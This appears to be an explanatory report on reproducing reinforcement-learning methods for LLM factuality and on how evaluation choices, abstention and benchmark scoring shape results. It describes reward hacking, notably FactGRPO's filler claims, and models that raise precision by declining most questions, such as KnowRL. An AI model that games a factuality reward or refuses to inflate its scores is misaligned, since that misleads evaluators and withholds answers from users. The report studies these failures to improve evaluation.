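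In the one stable run, the average reward settled at about −0.64. A refusal would have earned at least 0, even with the full penalty for bad formatting. The policy therefore avoided collapse because it did not learn to refuse, probably since it refused so rarely that training had few refusals to reinforce. A slightly different starting model might learn to refuse.

KnowRL's released checkpoint shows how a model can appear to improve by declining more questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on those it attempted rose, as published, but the resulting 5.7% represents only two correct answers out of 35. The share of questions it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

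### The common benchmark

For the second stage, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that are trained while the original parameters stay fixed. They tested on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions (which invite common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies and 253 factual requests from AlpacaFact.

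| Model | SimpleQA: right / declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 82.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
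| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 41.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two improvements on the long-answer tests were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's precision on biographies, with irrelevant claims excluded. But FAITH's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, so the gain isn't useful. The other was in FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies, again excluding irrelevant claims, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was no longer significant when K was raised from 20 to 23.

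In FactGRPO's results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, right answers rose from 34 to 52, while refusals fell from 812 to 414. Wrong answers therefore rose from 154 to 534, or about 21 extra errors for each extra right answer.

The factuality reward didn't cause this, because the model already gave 54 right answers and declined 416 questions after the imitation stage alone. Across the methods, the stage after imitation changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and long-answer precision and F1@K by less than three points. The common benchmark therefore mostly compares the example answers each method starts from, and is a weak test of the rewards.

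### Whether FactGRPO learned to write filler

Amatya and colleagues describe the filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies as reward hacking. Part of the evidence is convincing. The reward rises with the number of filler claims, and the relevance term contributes only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. In a run without that term, the model said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 out of 1 for the factual part of the reward.

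But the 36% figure doesn't show that training taught the model to add filler, because every method that wrote long answers had filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies. FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the count of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the untrained model and by only 1.1 for FactGRPO. On AlpacaFact, FactGRPO lost slightly more than the untrained model, 4.4 against 4.0. The reward clearly leaves room for filler, but the model barely exploited this in such a short run.

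The researchers scored the methods' answers with one another's rewards. Only the FactAlign and FactGRPO rewards gave their own method's answers higher scores than the untrained model's. FactGRPO's did so because every other model's answers failed its format check, which a model can pass without getting any facts right.

### How much the evaluation itself moves the score

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact. This is probably an overestimate, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked. Other choices made a larger difference:

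| Change in the evaluation | Score affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Untrained model's biography precision | 35% → 14% |
| K of 29 instead of 5 | Untrained model's F1@K on biographies | 0.44 → 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o as judge | Untrained model's TruthfulQA accuracy | 42% → 47% |
| Leaving out answers with no claims | FAITH's AlpacaFact precision | 10% → 78% |

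Amatya and colleagues conclude that such choices matter more than the choice of method. This is true of the gains, since the larger of the two significant gains came from three-word answers and the other was 0.017. But FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH about 25, and large losses remained under either judge, so the conclusion doesn't hold for the losses.

Checking claims against Wikipedia instead of web search shifted the models' scores by different amounts, which changed their ranking. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. It is not obvious which ranking is right, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and many of the rest may be true.

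Some of the variation is noise. When researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answer, it extracted identical claims less than half the time. Scoring one model twice on 64 prompts with FactAlign's test gave results 1.5 points apart. A developer should therefore score the old and new models in the same session on the same prompts, then compare them prompt by prompt.

### What the reproduction can't show about full-scale training

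The published FactGRPO gains came from updating all the model's parameters for nine times as many steps. They may be real, but only a run of similar size could test them. The reproduction shows that a developer with one or two graphics cards shouldn't expect to get these gains from the released materials.

FLAME's test on the common benchmark has a different weakness. FLAME avoids teaching unfamiliar facts by using the trained model's own answers to factual questions as examples, but in this test the examples came from Llama 2 70B, which is larger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. FAITH was again tested without its retrieval stage, which may supply most of its benefit, since FAITH reports an average gain of about 10 points for the full system.

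The researchers trained each method once on the common benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. A small real gain could also fail to reach statistical significance on a few hundred prompts.

They wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied by publication. They supplied the missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files. The other teams may have explanations that would change the conclusions.

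### What a developer should report

Precision can rise by the same amount in a model that has improved and in one that has mostly stopped answering. The invented figures below describe a model before training and two possible results of training, X and Y. The claim counts cover only the biographies that the model attempted.

| Measure | Before | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 90% | 90% |
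| Supported claims per answer | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Supported and relevant claims per answer | 14 | 17 | 5 |
| Precision without irrelevant claims | 74% | 89% | 83% |
| Biography requests declined | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| Coverage of a checklist, all requests | 60% | 68% | 18% |
| Short questions: right / wrong / declined | 40 / 50 / 10 | 42 / 30 / 28 | 20 / 5 / 75 |
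| Accuracy when attempting short questions | 44% | 58% | 80% |
| General skills | 60 | 60 | 52 |

X and Y have equal precision, and Y is more accurate on the requests it attempts. Y also makes the fewest false claims. But counting refusals, Y supplies about 3.5 relevant supported claims per request, compared with 13.7 for the original model and 16.3 for X. A developer could get much of Y's improvement without training by making the original model decline more often.

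Evaluators should therefore report claim counts, abstention and coverage alongside precision. Filtering out irrelevant claims shows how much of the apparent detail is filler, and a test of general skills shows what other abilities the model lost. Evaluators should also state whether they score refusals and answers without claims as zero or exclude them from the average, because that choice alone changed FAITH's precision by 68 points.

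The verifier used for the final evaluation should differ from the one used in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to label the training answers as factual or hallucinated and to grade the trained models. By GPT-4o-mini's grades, the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 7.2% to 0.8%, a reduction of eight ninths. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers, the same model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, which removed only about a sixth of the errors. The two tests measure different things, so this difference doesn't prove that the grades were inflated, but it does show why the paper needed the second test.

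People should also check a sample of claims, including some that the verifier rejected, without knowing which model wrote each claim or what the verifier decided. Amatya and colleagues had two of their team audit 300 claims and found that VeriScore was usually right when it accepted a claim but wrong about a third of the time when it rejected one. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, correcting for the errors would raise precision from 35% to about 57%.

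With 200 claims from each model, one per answer, and precision of around 80%, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points could be due to chance.

### Accuracy and abstention in current models

Some public benchmarks measure a model's accuracy separately from how often it guesses. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At its launch, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 39% accuracy for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, but hallucination rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4.

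The hallucination rate here is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals).

The hallucination rate is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer, but it is easy to misread as a share of all questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%. The model answered 57% of questions correctly, so the rate applies to the other 43%, and it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. The table shows the same conversion for several 2026 results, using figures from that article and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

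| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 23% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |

Gemini 4 Argon's share of right answers was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, and its share of wrong answers was about 15 points lower. Judged on accuracy alone, Argon looks worse.

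Argon (42) and Astra (43) are almost level on the benchmark's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but Astra gives considerably more right answers and considerably more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

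In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so current scores aren't comparable with those above. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The published figures imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Carbon was available only to selected users in late October.

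Combining the two measures can bring back an incentive to refuse. Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, the same as a model that answered half the questions correctly and the rest wrongly.

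These comparisons involve finished products that differ in size, training data and other ways, so they can't show which reward reduced hallucination. They also use short questions without web search. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. It checks whether each cited source exists and, separately, whether the source supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on research questions. Web search cut reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, but the model's claims still went beyond their sources 29.5% of the time, down from 83.9%. A developer who checked only that the references existed would have missed most of the remaining errors.
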